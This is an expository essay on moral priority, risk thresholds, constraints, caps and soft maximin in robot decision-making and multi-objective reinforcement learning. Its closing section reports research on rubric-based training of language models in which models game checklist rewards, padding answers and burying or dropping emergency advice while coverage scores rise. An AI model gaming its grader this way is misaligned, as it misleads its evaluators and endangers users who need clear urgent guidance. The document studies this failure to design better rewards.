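*Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Bjorndahl, London and Zollman, 2017) starts from Kant's distinction between dignity and price. It proposes that some risks to people are morally insignificant, so someone can accept them for a material benefit without treating people as if they had a price. Most of us think this way about crossing the road to buy bread. But whether a risk is insignificant can't depend on the size of the benefit. If a one-in-a-million risk were insignificant when 400 objects were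 at stake but significant when only one was, there would again be an exchange rate between objects and risks to life.

A fixed risk threshold also has a strange result. A robot that ignores every risk below one in a million will accept a risk just below that threshold to save a single teacup, but refuse a risk just above it to save every object in the world.

Lee-Stronach defends a threshold that varies with the situation. The right threshold is the one that would give the best results on average if the decision-maker followed it as a rule, given the stakes, the quality of the evidence and the time available. An official who investigated every conspiracy theory about public safety would do her job badly, even though each theory has some chance of being true.

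In Lee-Stronach's main example, an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Pedestrian safety has strict priority over passengers' enjoyment. If she raises the limit, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, with a safety loss of 1,000. If she leaves it alone, there is a 45% chance of carelessness, with a loss of 2. The expected losses are 1 and 0.9, so under strict priority she should leave the limit alone. Lee-Stronach then has her ignore any possibility that is less than 1/99 as likely as the most likely one. She therefore ignores the 0.1% chance, the expected loss from raising the limit falls to zero, and she raises it.

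The example seems to me to show that the threshold can lead to a bad decision, though it was meant to show the opposite. By ignoring the small chance, the official picks the option with the larger expected loss of safety, the thing she cares about most. Limited time or attention doesn't excuse this, because she already had the figure. Lee-Stronach concedes in a later chapter that more capable agents might be able to take tiny probabilities into account, and the original problem would then return for such agents, including a robot that calculates risks to nine decimal places.

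Lee-Stronach argues that the problem of combined risks comes from describing one decision in two ways. Suppose carelessness is unlikely enough to ignore on weekdays and at weekends taken separately, but not over the whole week. The official has to decide whether she cares about the risk to particular groups, such as children who are out at weekends, or about the chance that anyone will die. Once she has chosen a description, she gets only one answer. This is a fair reply for a single decision, but it helps less if the robot reaches the east door first and the west door ten minutes later, because the robot then makes two decisions, each with its own description.

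### A threshold from dominance

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold instead of choosing one, using stochastic dominance, a principle that is very hard to reject. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one of them. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket is just as likely to pay at least $1 and more likely to pay $2, so nobody who prefers more money should choose the heads ticket.

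Tarsney applies this to someone who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a football match. Keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any boredom. The burning building has the same structure if the robot does not know whether anyone is inside. Let q be the probability that someone is, and suppose that searching would save them but lose the storeroom. The possible results, from best to worst, are:

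1. The robot searches and saves someone.
2. The robot protects the storeroom of an empty building.
3. The robot searches an empty building and loses the storeroom.
4. The robot protects the storeroom and someone dies.

Only searching can lead to the best result, and it never leads to the worst. The probability of a result at least as good as the second best is q for searching and 1 − q for protecting the storeroom. Searching therefore dominates exactly when q, the chance that someone is inside, is at least 50%.

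This threshold is far too high, although it is not arbitrary and does not depend on the number of objects. With a 49% chance that someone is inside, dominance does not stop the robot from going to the storeroom. The original robot, with its 1,000 points for a person and 400 objects to save, would have searched at any chance above 40%. Dominance only rules options out, so a designer could add a stricter rule, but that rule would need its own justification. Tarsney also uses dominance to answer the problem of combined risks, and describes the answer as "intuitively imperfect".

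### Risks that would need explaining

Smith raises a further problem for thresholds, which is that what you ignore depends on how you divide up the outcomes. In the example, your friend has a headache and there are ten million identical pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. You ignore any outcome with a probability below one in five million. If "my friend takes a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is one in a million, so you have to consider it. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, so you can ignore all ten. If every pill is a separate outcome, all ten million outcomes fall below the threshold and you have nothing on which to base a decision.

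Lee-Stronach's version avoids this collapse because it compares each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome, which is therefore never ignored. But its advice still depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we sort the pills into painkillers and poison, poison is about a millionth as likely as a painkiller, so we ignore it. If we list every pill separately, they are all equally likely, so we can't ignore any of them.

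Smith decides which risks to ignore by how abnormal they are instead of how improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, and Smith calls risk measured this way normic risk. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car has a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy, something must have gone wrong, perhaps because the brakes failed or someone ran into the road. If you pick a pill at random and it turns out to be poisoned, no special explanation is needed, because you had to pick one of the pills. After setting aside the abnormal outcomes, Smith still uses ordinary probabilities and a list of utilities to choose between options.

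Dividing an outcome into parts makes each part less probable, but not necessarily more abnormal. Smith gives the example of someone who spends an hour in a quarantine ward without protection and has an 80% chance of infection. The average chance for any one second is about 0.02%, but an infection in that second would be no stranger than an infection in any other. Smith formalizes this by ranking outcomes by abnormality, with 0 for the most normal. The rank of "X or Y" is the lower of the two ranks, whereas the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up. At least one possible outcome of any action therefore has a rank of 0, so the threshold can never discard every outcome.

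This fits the fire example quite well. If someone died because the robot stopped to shut a door in a burning building, the death would need no special explanation, so the robot can't ignore that risk. But if everyone who works in the building has been counted outside and the doors were locked, the presence of a person in a cupboard would need one, and the robot may turn to the storeroom.

The difficulty is that normal outcomes can be extremely unlikely and abnormal ones quite likely. Smith accepts that it would be wrong to give someone a pill from the pile even if only one in a billion were poisoned, although driving to the pharmacy is permissible. Yet if the drive has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, it is a hundred times as dangerous as the pill.

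The rule for ranks also means that abnormal risks stay abnormal however many we combine. This removes the puzzle about two doors but creates a serious problem. Suppose a company's robots make 100 million of these short drives. On average, about ten people will die, and the chance of at least one death is about 99.995%. Yet if each fatal accident is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the outcome that at least one happens. Smith acknowledges that a highly probable outcome can count as ignorable, calls this troubling, and leaves it for later work. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and holds only that people may ignore abnormal risks, not that they must. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that no theory of how people should decide can accept the normic account.

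### Priority for people in German law

A version of this priority appears in the 20 rules for automated driving that a German ethics commission, appointed by the transport minister, published in June 2017. Under the seventh rule, protecting human life has top priority in dangerous situations that remain unavoidable despite every technical precaution. As far as is technically feasible, the car's software must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.

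Parliament put a similar requirement into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. Under section 1e, an autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If human lives are at risk either way, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

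The two texts give priority to slightly different things. The commission puts preventing any personal injury ahead of preventing property damage, so the car should presumably wreck a parked van to spare someone a broken finger. The statute gives the highest priority only to life and leaves open how much a broken finger matters compared with a van.

Neither text gives a probability. The commission's seventh rule is about preventing injuries, and is worded as if it were certain which manoeuvre would cause one. A real car might estimate that braking straight ahead has a 0.01% chance of injuring a cyclist, while swerving into the van has none. Read strictly, the rule requires the car to hit the van, even if the chance of injuring the cyclist were one in a billion.

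The German rules give people strict priority only when harm has become unavoidable, which keeps cars from behaving like the robot with the cupboards. For ordinary driving, the commission's second rule allows the authorities to license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it calls a positive balance of risks. This standard compares automated cars with human drivers rather than with no driving at all, so it permits some deaths for the sake of transporting people and goods. Engineers still have to decide when ordinary driving becomes an unavoidable accident, and that decision implicitly sets a risk threshold.

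## Thresholds, caps and constraints

Most designers want something between a plain sum and strict priority. They can limit the risk to the person, cap the total value of the objects, or treat small differences in risk as ties.

### A limit on risk

A constraint is a limit an option must meet before its other merits count. The designer might tell the robot to save as many objects as possible while keeping the person's risk of death at or below 1%. Suppose the robot can shut one or two fire doors before it carries the person out.

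| Plan | Risk of death | Objects saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue the person at once | 0% | 0 |
| Shut the near door first | 0.5% | 300 |
| Shut both doors first | 2% | 400 |

Under strict priority, the robot rescues the person at once. With the original 1,000 points for a person and 1 for each object, it shuts both doors, because shutting the far door saves 100 more objects and the extra risk to the person lowers the expected score by only 15 points. With a 1% limit on that risk, the robot is not allowed to shut both doors every time, however many objects the far room holds.

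The standard model for decisions over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which together determine the probabilities of the next state and the rewards. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of other quantities within limits. To limit the risk of death, the designer can make one of these quantities 1 at the step when the person dies and 0 at every other step. Its expected total is then the probability of death.

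Because the limit applies to an average, the robot can do better than shutting only the near door every time. It can shut both doors in a randomly chosen third of fires, which brings the overall risk to exactly 1% and saves 333 objects on average instead of 300. A designer who thought a 2% risk was too high may be surprised that the robot takes that risk in a third of fires.

This behaviour conflicts with the independence axiom. The robot ranks shutting one door above shutting both, so independence requires it to rank shutting one door above any gamble between the two plans. Shakerinava and colleagues note that constrained processes violate both independence and continuity, while strict priority violates only continuity.

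The designer could forbid random choices, but that makes the problem harder to solve. According to Miura, Wray and Zilberstein's *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), finding the best policy that never randomises is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. If the robot may randomise, ordinary linear programming is enough.

The best policy can also depend on where the robot's runs tend to begin. Suppose half its fires are in warehouses and half are in flats, and the 1% limit applies to the average risk over all of them. If the robot takes no risks in flats, it can take a 2% risk in warehouses. If only a quarter of its fires are in warehouses, it can take a 4% risk there. A person in a warehouse is then in more danger because a larger share of the robot's fires are in flats.

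### The exchange rate inside a constraint

A common way to solve a constrained problem is to turn it back into a sum. The algorithm maximises

objects saved − λ × probability of death

and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes, raising it when the risk is above the limit and lowering it when the risk is below. The multiplier is an exchange rate, since it gives the number of objects that make up for one death.

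In the example, λ settles at the value that makes the robot indifferent between shutting one door and shutting both. The far door saves 100 more objects and adds 1.5 percentage points of risk, so

λ = 100 / 0.015 ≈ 6,667

The designer set a limit of 1% without specifying an exchange rate, but at that limit the robot trades safety at a rate of one life for 6,667 objects, because raising the limit by 0.15 percentage points would save another ten objects on average. A designer who finds this rate too low can tighten the limit. Below 0.5%, the choice is between shutting the near door and rescuing the person at once, and λ rises to 300 / 0.005, or 60,000.

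With a fixed weight, the robot's behaviour can depend on how many objects the rooms hold. If the person has a weight of 10,000, the robot shuts only the near door, but it would shut both doors if both rooms held ten times as many objects. Under the 1% limit, λ would rise tenfold and the robot's behaviour would stay the same.

Constraints have a serious weakness. When the best plan is already within the limit, the multiplier λ is zero, so nothing rewards the robot for making the person safer still. Suppose it can save 400 objects at a 0.9% risk of death or 399 objects at no risk. With a limit of 1%, it takes the risk to save one more object. Over 1,000 such fires, it would save 1,000 more objects, and about nine people would die. The original robot would have given up the object, because it loses nine points for a 0.9% risk. A designer can combine a limit with a penalty for risk below it,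 but then has to choose a weight for the penalty.

Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways of planning a path to a target when part of the ground is unsafe. A path's cost C is its length, and its risk R is the portion in the unsafe region.

| Method | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Constraint | C, among paths with R no higher than a limit δ |
| Penalty | C + λR |
| Strict priority | R, with C used only to break ties |

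In the paper's illustration, strict priority leads to a longer path that avoids the unsafe region completely, while the penalty leads to a shorter path that cuts through part of it. The constraint can give either path, depending on δ, and gives the safe one when δ is zero.

The constraint and strict priority no longer agree when no path is completely safe. If smoke has already left the person with at least a 10% risk of death, no plan meets a 1% limit, so the constraint doesn't determine what the robot should do. Under strict priority, the robot would still choose the safest plan.

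### Thresholds and slack

One way to avoid that gap is thresholded lexicographic ordering, which compares goals in order of importance but stops counting improvements in a goal once it reaches a set level. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines this ordering by replacing each goal's value v with the smaller of v and its threshold τ, except for the last goal, which has no threshold.

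Suppose the threshold τ is a 99% chance of survival. Rescuing the person at once gives 100% and shutting the near door first gives 99.5%, so both count as 99% and the robot chooses between them by comparing what happens to the objects. Shutting both doors gives only 98%, so the robot rejects it. If smoke lowers every plan's chance of survival by ten points, all three fall below the threshold, and the robot rescues the person at once because that plan has the highest chance. The robot always has a best plan, but in a bad fire it goes back to ignoring the objects.

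Slack sets the limit relative to the best result available. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015), Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib let the designer set how far each goal may fall below its best achievable value to benefit the goals after it. With a slack of one percentage point, the robot in the smoky building compares 90%, 89.5% and 88%, and may still shut the near door. Tercan and Prabhu compare a threshold to asking for a trip of at most 30 minutes, and slack to asking for one that takes at most 20% longer than the fastest route.

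Wray and colleagues tested slack on a simulated car that can drive itself on main roads but needs a driver on other roads. When the driver is alert, the car prioritizes travel time but may take up to ten seconds longer to use roads where it can drive itself. When the driver is tired, it prioritizes sparing the driver effort. On maps of ten American cities, their algorithm took at most about four and a half times as long to run on an ordinary processor as one that used a weighted sum.

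They also proved that a weighted sum cannot always produce the same behaviour. In their example, one pair of states requires a weight of exactly 1/3 on the first goal and another pair requires exactly 2/3, so no single weight works for both. The example relies on the order of priority changing from state to state and involves no slack, so it does not show that slack alone can produce behaviour that a weighted sum cannot.

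A designer who allows slack has to stop many small losses from adding up to a large one. If the agent may lose up to η at every step, its total discounted loss can reach

η × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = η / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. To keep the total within δ, Wray and colleagues therefore set η to (1 − γ)δ. With a discount factor of 0.99, a total slack of ten seconds allows a loss of only a tenth of a second at each decision.

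This guarantee makes the method very cautious. A detour that causes a one-time delay of five seconds would fit easily within the total slack, but the method rules it out because it exceeds the limit for a single step. Tercan and Prabhu report that slacks small enough to preserve the guarantee are generally too small for the designer's other preferences to have much effect. Miura and colleagues cite a proof by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein that the resulting policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the total slack.

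Miura and colleagues avoid the problem by applying slack only to the total. They first find the best achievable value for the most important goal. They then optimise the next goal while keeping the first within the slack of its best value, and repeat this for each remaining goal. Each constrained problem has a solution because the policy from the previous stage already meets the limits.

In one test, a simulated vehicle had to find a survivor quickly and use little fuel. As the researchers increased the slack, the step-by-step method jumped from one balance of time and fuel to another, while their own method shifted more gradually. However, their method still has to randomise. Allowing more slack on the most important goal can also make the third goal worse, because the second goal improves and the limit based on it tightens.

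Thresholds cause a further problem for agents that learn by trial and error. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the best return obtainable from each state onwards, but whether a robot meets a threshold for the whole run also depends on what happened before that state. If the robot must get the person out within ten minutes, whether it has time to shut a door depends on the time already used as well as its position.

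Tercan and Prabhu found that thresholded versions of Q-learning also fail on a common type of task, in which the main goal is to reach a destination and the other goals concern the route. Some agents never arrive. This can happen when an agent could still reach the destination later whatever it does now, so all its actions tie on the main goal. It then stands still to meet a lesser goal, such as saving power, and makes the same choice at each step. They propose adjusting the policy directly to improve the most important goal that is still below its threshold, while protecting more important goals. Their method worked on several of the tasks where Q-learning had failed, but they present it as promising rather than as a complete solution.

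### Capping the value of objects

A cap limits how many points a class of goods can contribute. Suppose the designer replaces one point per object with

C × (1 − e^(−n/200))

where n is the number of undamaged objects and C is the cap. With C = 500, the first object is worth about 2.5 points and each further one is worth slightly less. The total is 316 points for 200 objects, 432 for 400 and 499 for 1,200. It never exceeds 500, so no number of objects outweighs the certain death of a person worth 1,000.

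Small risks are a different matter. If shutting the storeroom's doors first saves every object but adds a probability p of death, the robot shuts them whenever

p × 1,000 < 500 × (1 − e^(−n/200))

With 1,200 objects, it accepts any risk up to 49.9%. With 400, it accepts up to 43%, slightly more than the 40% it accepted before the designer added the cap, because the curve makes the first few hundred objects worth more than a point each.

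Saving objects can add at most the cap, C, to the robot's expected value, and a probability p of death subtracts p × W, where W is the person's weight. The robot therefore never accepts a risk above C/W, but it accepts any risk below C/W if it can save enough objects. To keep the risk under one in a million with a cap of 500, the designer needs a W of at least 500 million.

That weight is still very large, but it works for every storeroom because the cap replaces the unknown number of objects with a number the designer chooses.

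A cap on the points for objects keeps them from outweighing a person only if it applies to the total over the whole run. If the robot can instead earn up to 500 points from objects at every step, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the objects can contribute up to 50,000 points, as much as 50 people at 1,000 points each.

A cap can also fail when it applies separately to each group of objects. Suppose the designer gives each of three storerooms its own cap of 500 points. Together the rooms can contribute up to 1,500 points, which is more than the person's value. With 400 objects in each room, the total is 1,297 points and the robot leaves the person to die. The same 1,200 objects in a single room would be worth only 499 points.

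A cap shared by all three rooms fixes this, but it makes each object's value depend on how many others are safe. If the other two rooms have burned, the 400 objects in the third are worth 432 points, and the robot will accept up to a 43% risk to the person to save them. If the other two rooms are safe, the same objects are worth about 8 points, and the robot will accept a risk of at most 0.8%. This may be reasonable for interchangeable chairs, but it is harder to defend if the rooms belong to different people, because one owner's possessions then count for almost nothing once the neighbours' are safe.

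A shared cap also requires a shared count. If three robots work in separate rooms without communicating, or one robot restarts its count in each room, the cap again applies to each room separately.

The curve also makes the robot cautious when it gambles with objects, even if the designer added the cap only to protect people. With one point per object, the robot is indifferent between saving 200 objects for certain and taking an even chance of saving 400 or none. Under the cap, the certain option is worth 316 points and the gamble is worth 216.

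### Ignoring small differences

Most practical versions of strict priority treat nearly equal risks as ties. These ties are not transitive, since A can be close to B and B close to C when A is not close to C. An ordering with ties of this kind is a semiorder. In a lexicographic semiorder, the chooser moves on to the next attribute whenever the difference on the current one is too small to count.

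Suppose the robot ignores differences in risk of less than one percentage point.

| Plan | Risk of death | Objects saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0 |
| B | 0.8% | 200 |
| C | 1.6% | 400 |

The agent prefers B to A and C to B because the risks in each pair are close, so it chooses based on the objects. But it prefers A to C because a 1.6-point difference in risk is too large to ignore. These preferences are circular, so its choice can depend on the order in which it considers the plans.

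The losses can become much larger if the robot revises its plan in stages. Suppose each revision saves ten more objects and adds 0.8 percentage points to the person's risk of death. The robot compares each new plan only with the previous one, so it accepts every revision. After 50 revisions, it accepts a 40% risk of death to save 500 objects. After 125, it saves 1,250 objects and the person is certain to die. The robot would have rejected that plan if it had compared it with the first one.

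Slack on the total prevents this drift because the robot compares every plan with the safest one available. With a slack of one point, it may choose B but not C. Its choice can still depend on a plan it was not going to use. If something blocks plan A, B becomes the safest plan left and C falls within one point of it, so the robot switches from B to C and takes twice the risk.

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1969 that people sometimes ignore small differences in probability when choosing between gambles. For example, three gambles might offer a 29% chance of $500, a 38% chance of $450 and a 46% chance of $400. Someone who ignores differences in probability below ten points will prefer $500 to $450 and $450 to $400, because the prize is larger. The same person will prefer the $400 gamble to the $500 gamble, because those probabilities differ by 17 points.

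Later tests suggest that few people do this consistently. *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making* (Birnbaum, 2010) describes an experiment by Birnbaum and Gutierrez that used Tversky's gambles and versions with prizes 100 times as large. In the experiment's second part, only 14 of 361 people gave the predicted circular answers both times they answered the questions. In Birnbaum's own test with similar gambles, none of 266 students did.

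Birnbaum also tested whether small differences that people seem to ignore one at a time can affect their choices when combined. He offered 242 students a choice between a risky gamble with a top prize of $100 and a safer one with a top prize of $51. At first, the risky gamble paid $100 with a 90% chance and $50 otherwise, while the safer one paid either $51 or $50.

| Change to the gambles | Share choosing the safer gamble |
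|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Chance of $100 cut to 10% | 33% |
| Lower prizes cut to $0 (risky) and $10 (safer) | 22% |
| Both changes | 79% |

Most students stayed with the risky gamble when Birnbaum made either change alone but switched when he made both. No lexicographic semiorder predicts that pattern for these choices, but a rule that weighs prizes and probabilities together does.

In another experiment, 238 students made the same eight choices twice. Birnbaum had predicted the answers with a model that combines prizes and probabilities, and 96 students matched it on all 16 choices. Only 15 matched any of the 480 versions of the lexicographic semiorder on both rounds.

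The results are evidence against the claim that a semiorder describes how people generally choose. But the participants were students choosing between small gambles for money, so the results do not settle how people would weigh a risk to someone's life, or how a robot should.

### Soft maximin

The devices above all use a limit or cut-off, except for the cap, which makes the value of objects level off gradually. Some researchers instead apply a curve to the scores for every goal. A maximin rule counts only the goal that is doing worst, while a soft maximin rule counts all of them but gives much more weight to bad results than to good ones.

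Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021), tested several such rules. One, which they call exponential loss aversion, scores each goal as 1 − e^(−x), the same curve as the cap. Their most successful rule uses that curve only for losses:

- f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero
- f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x is zero or below

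The agent adds the transformed scores for all its goals. Suppose a death scores −10 and each object scores 0.01, which keeps the original ratio of 1,000 to 1. The death's transformed score is about −22,025. Because the logarithm has no upper limit, enough objects can still outweigh the death, but the number needed has more than 9,500 digits.

That protection depends on the scale of the scores. If every score is divided by ten, so that a death scores −1 and each object scores 0.001, their ratio stays the same, but the death's transformed score is only −1.72, and 4,575 objects are enough to outweigh it. In a plain sum, the same division would not change how many objects it takes to outweigh a death.

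The result also depends on whether the agent transforms the scores before or after averaging over chance. Smith and colleagues apply the curve to expected returns. If a death scores −10, a 1% risk of death has an expected score of −0.1, which the curve changes to −0.105. Twelve objects make up for that risk, compared with ten in a plain sum. The robot would therefore risk someone's life at 1% for twelve teacups, although it would never leave them to certain death for the contents of any storeroom.

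If the robot transformed the result of each possible run and then averaged, a 1% risk of death would lower the average by about 220 points, and the number of objects needed to offset it would have 98 digits. A one-in-a-million risk would lower the average by only 0.022 points, which three objects would offset. With this order of calculation, the value of saving another object depends on how many the robot has already saved, so the robot cannot choose well by looking only at its current surroundings. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) studies this order and gives an algorithm that finds a policy close to the best one when the number of rewards is fixed. The paper reports that simpler methods can do much worse.

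Smith and colleagues compared their rules with a thresholded method in four small simulated worlds. In one, the agent had to deliver bottles without dropping any, and in another it had to push a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner. They repeated each test with the task reward or the safety penalty multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100 to see how much the choice of units mattered.

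The methods performed about equally well by the end of training, but they differed in how many mistakes they made while learning. With breakable bottles, the split rule averaged 5.6 points during training and the thresholded method averaged 2.6. Multiplying the task reward by 100 barely affected the split rule's score, but it lowered the score for exponential loss aversion from 4.6 to −16.3.

The split rule was less reliable when the researchers changed the safety penalty. Multiplying the penalty by 100 lowered the split rule's score with breakable bottles to −4.3, below the thresholded method's −0.2. In the box-pushing task, dividing the penalty by ten lowered the split rule's score from 11.1 to −14.4 and the thresholded method's from 10.9 to −15.2. No rule was clearly best across all the tests. To compare the rules, the researchers had to combine safety and performance into one score. They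 used a weighted sum in which a unit of safety counted for 10 to 50 units of performance, depending on the task.

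## Checklist rewards for language models, and gates that stop compensation

Developers now train some language models on rewards that are weighted sums of dozens of terms. Experiments on these models can show what a learning algorithm does when many small terms can make up for missing an essential one.

### Checklists as rewards

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but it can't check whether medical advice is good. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each question therefore comes with a checklist, or rubric, of things that a good answer should do. A judge, usually another language model, marks each item, and the reward is

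R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (total of the positive weights)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds item i in the answer and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the item's weight. Items that describe mistakes have negative weights, and a result below 0 counts as 0.

Suppose a user reports crushing chest pain. The checklist gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of ten minor items, such as explaining what cholesterol is. One answer tells the user to call an ambulance and covers two minor items, so it scores 14 out of 30, or 0.47. Another never mentions an ambulance but covers the other eight minor items, so it scores 16 out of 30, or 0.53. Training on this reward favours the second answer.

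Adding up the items has two advantages. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded RL*, point out that most answers early in training are flawed, and that partial credit separates the bad ones from the nearly complete ones. A sum also averages out the judge's mistakes if its mistakes on different items are independent.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on compensation. Its researchers used checklists to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions. They then tested the models on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, and gave the answers two scores. Coverage, the score researchers usually publish, is based on the detailed checklist for each conversation. Appropriateness is based on separate criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training.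 It measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Qwen3-8B's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When two judge models compared the original and trained Qwen3-4B without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the original in 66% of the comparisons it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 94%.

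The trained model's answers were about four times as long, and they often buried the essential advice instead of leaving it out. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 came after 2,165 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model's answer ran to 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was to avoid wordiness that could distract the user from seeking care.

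The measured damage therefore depends on how strictly the judge grades buried advice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recorded the 28-point fall, while a judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a fall of 8 points. The larger figure is credible because DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with doctors' verdicts almost as well as the average doctor did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Equal pay for unequal effort

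Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's answer satisfies item i. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward is the weighted sum of these probabilities, so raising pᵢ increases it at a rate of

wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

This rate is the same however hard the item is and whatever else the answer gets wrong. Suppose the same amount of training could make the model either 1 percentage point more likely to get an emergency decision right or 30 points more likely to remind the user to drink water. If the two items have equal weights, improving the reminder adds 30 times as much reward. If the decision has ten times the weight, improving the reminder still adds three times as much.

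This argument is about the reward and doesn't prove what any particular algorithm will learn. A model that could satisfy every item would gain no reward by skipping the hard ones. But the researchers checked the incentive before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
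| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |

Deleting the most important advice changed the reward no more than rewording did. Removing this advice from an answer and adding one medical term would probably raise its score.

Training on a weighted sum did less damage where a model earned less by just mentioning things. On a more general test of appropriateness, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. Science checklists asked for things like derivations, which a model can't provide just by mentioning them, but the model could still earn points by adding correct material that nobody had asked for. In creative and practical writing, scores rose by 16.0 points, and the researchers could not fully explain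 why.

### Testing other explanations

The researchers changed one thing at a time to see whether something other than addition was responsible. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical items given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
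| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Weighted sum, extra item for staying on topic | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. The penalty for drift restored most of the appropriateness only when it was so strong that the model learned little. Weaker penalties left appropriateness at 25.8 and 27.9.

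The training data alone did not cause the fall. When the researchers trained the original model to imitate example answers from the same collection, its appropriateness rose to 66.3. The result also did not depend on a single evaluator, since GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked eleven models in nearly the same order. But one judge, Doubao-mini, supplied the training rewards, and a stricter judge might have rewarded buried advice less.

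Tripling the weight of critical items didn't help, although a factor of three is small compared with the weights that protected the person in the fire. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested moving weight towards the items on which the judge's verdicts vary most. On unfamiliar questions, this did worse than leaving the weights alone, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those items. Ignoring a random 20 to 50% of the items during training worked better. It reduced how much answers deteriorated late in training, though the best version of each model was about as good as without it.

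The last row of the table shows that some of the damage came from leaving out an important attribute, rather than from addition itself. The extra item rewarded the model for answering the question, staying within its scope and suiting the user. Including it recovered 8.2 points of appropriateness, even though the reward was still a sum. The researchers gave this item a large weight, between a fifth and half of the checklist's original total, and they note that it is nearly the same as the doctors' criteria.

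In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already attributed a similar result to items missing from the checklists. About 90% of the weight in their checklists rewarded including particular content, and only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. Judges who saw no checklist rated the trained model higher on completeness but lower on everything else, including overall quality.

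A designer can also raise the weights of the items that forbid mistakes. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) includes instructions for a judge to set each of these weights so that violating the item subtracts at least as many points as the answer could gain from the content that item covers. This is the same idea as making the person's weight larger than the objects' greatest possible total, except that the judge estimates the total for each answer.

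### Groups that pass or fail together

The researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* propose replacing most of the addition with all-or-nothing groups. They sort each checklist into two to five groups, and a group earns credit only if the answer complies with every item in it. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with item i, which for a mistake means avoiding it, and 0 otherwise. The score of group k is the product

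Sₖ = q₁ × q₂ × … (over the items in group k)

and its weight Wₖ is the sum of its items' weights, ignoring minus signs. With K groups, the reward is

R = (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + W_K S_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

If the items hold independently of one another, raising pᵢ now increases the expected reward at a rate of

(Wₖ / total weight) × (the probabilities of the group's other items, multiplied together)

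Suppose four items of equal weight form a group with 40% of the total. In a plain sum, the rate for each item would be 0.1. In the group, it is 0.4 × 0.9³, or about 0.29, if each of the other three items is 90% likely to hold, and about 0.003 if each is only 20% likely. Grouping makes it more valuable to complete the whole group, while satisfying single items in a group that will fail anyway adds almost nothing to the reward.

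Each group also has a failure clause, which describes something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail. Once the clause applies, nothing else in that group can restore its credit, whereas in a plain sum an answer can make up for a penalty by adding more material.

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original items in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
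| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| The same without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One group for the whole checklist | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall mark out of 10 for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

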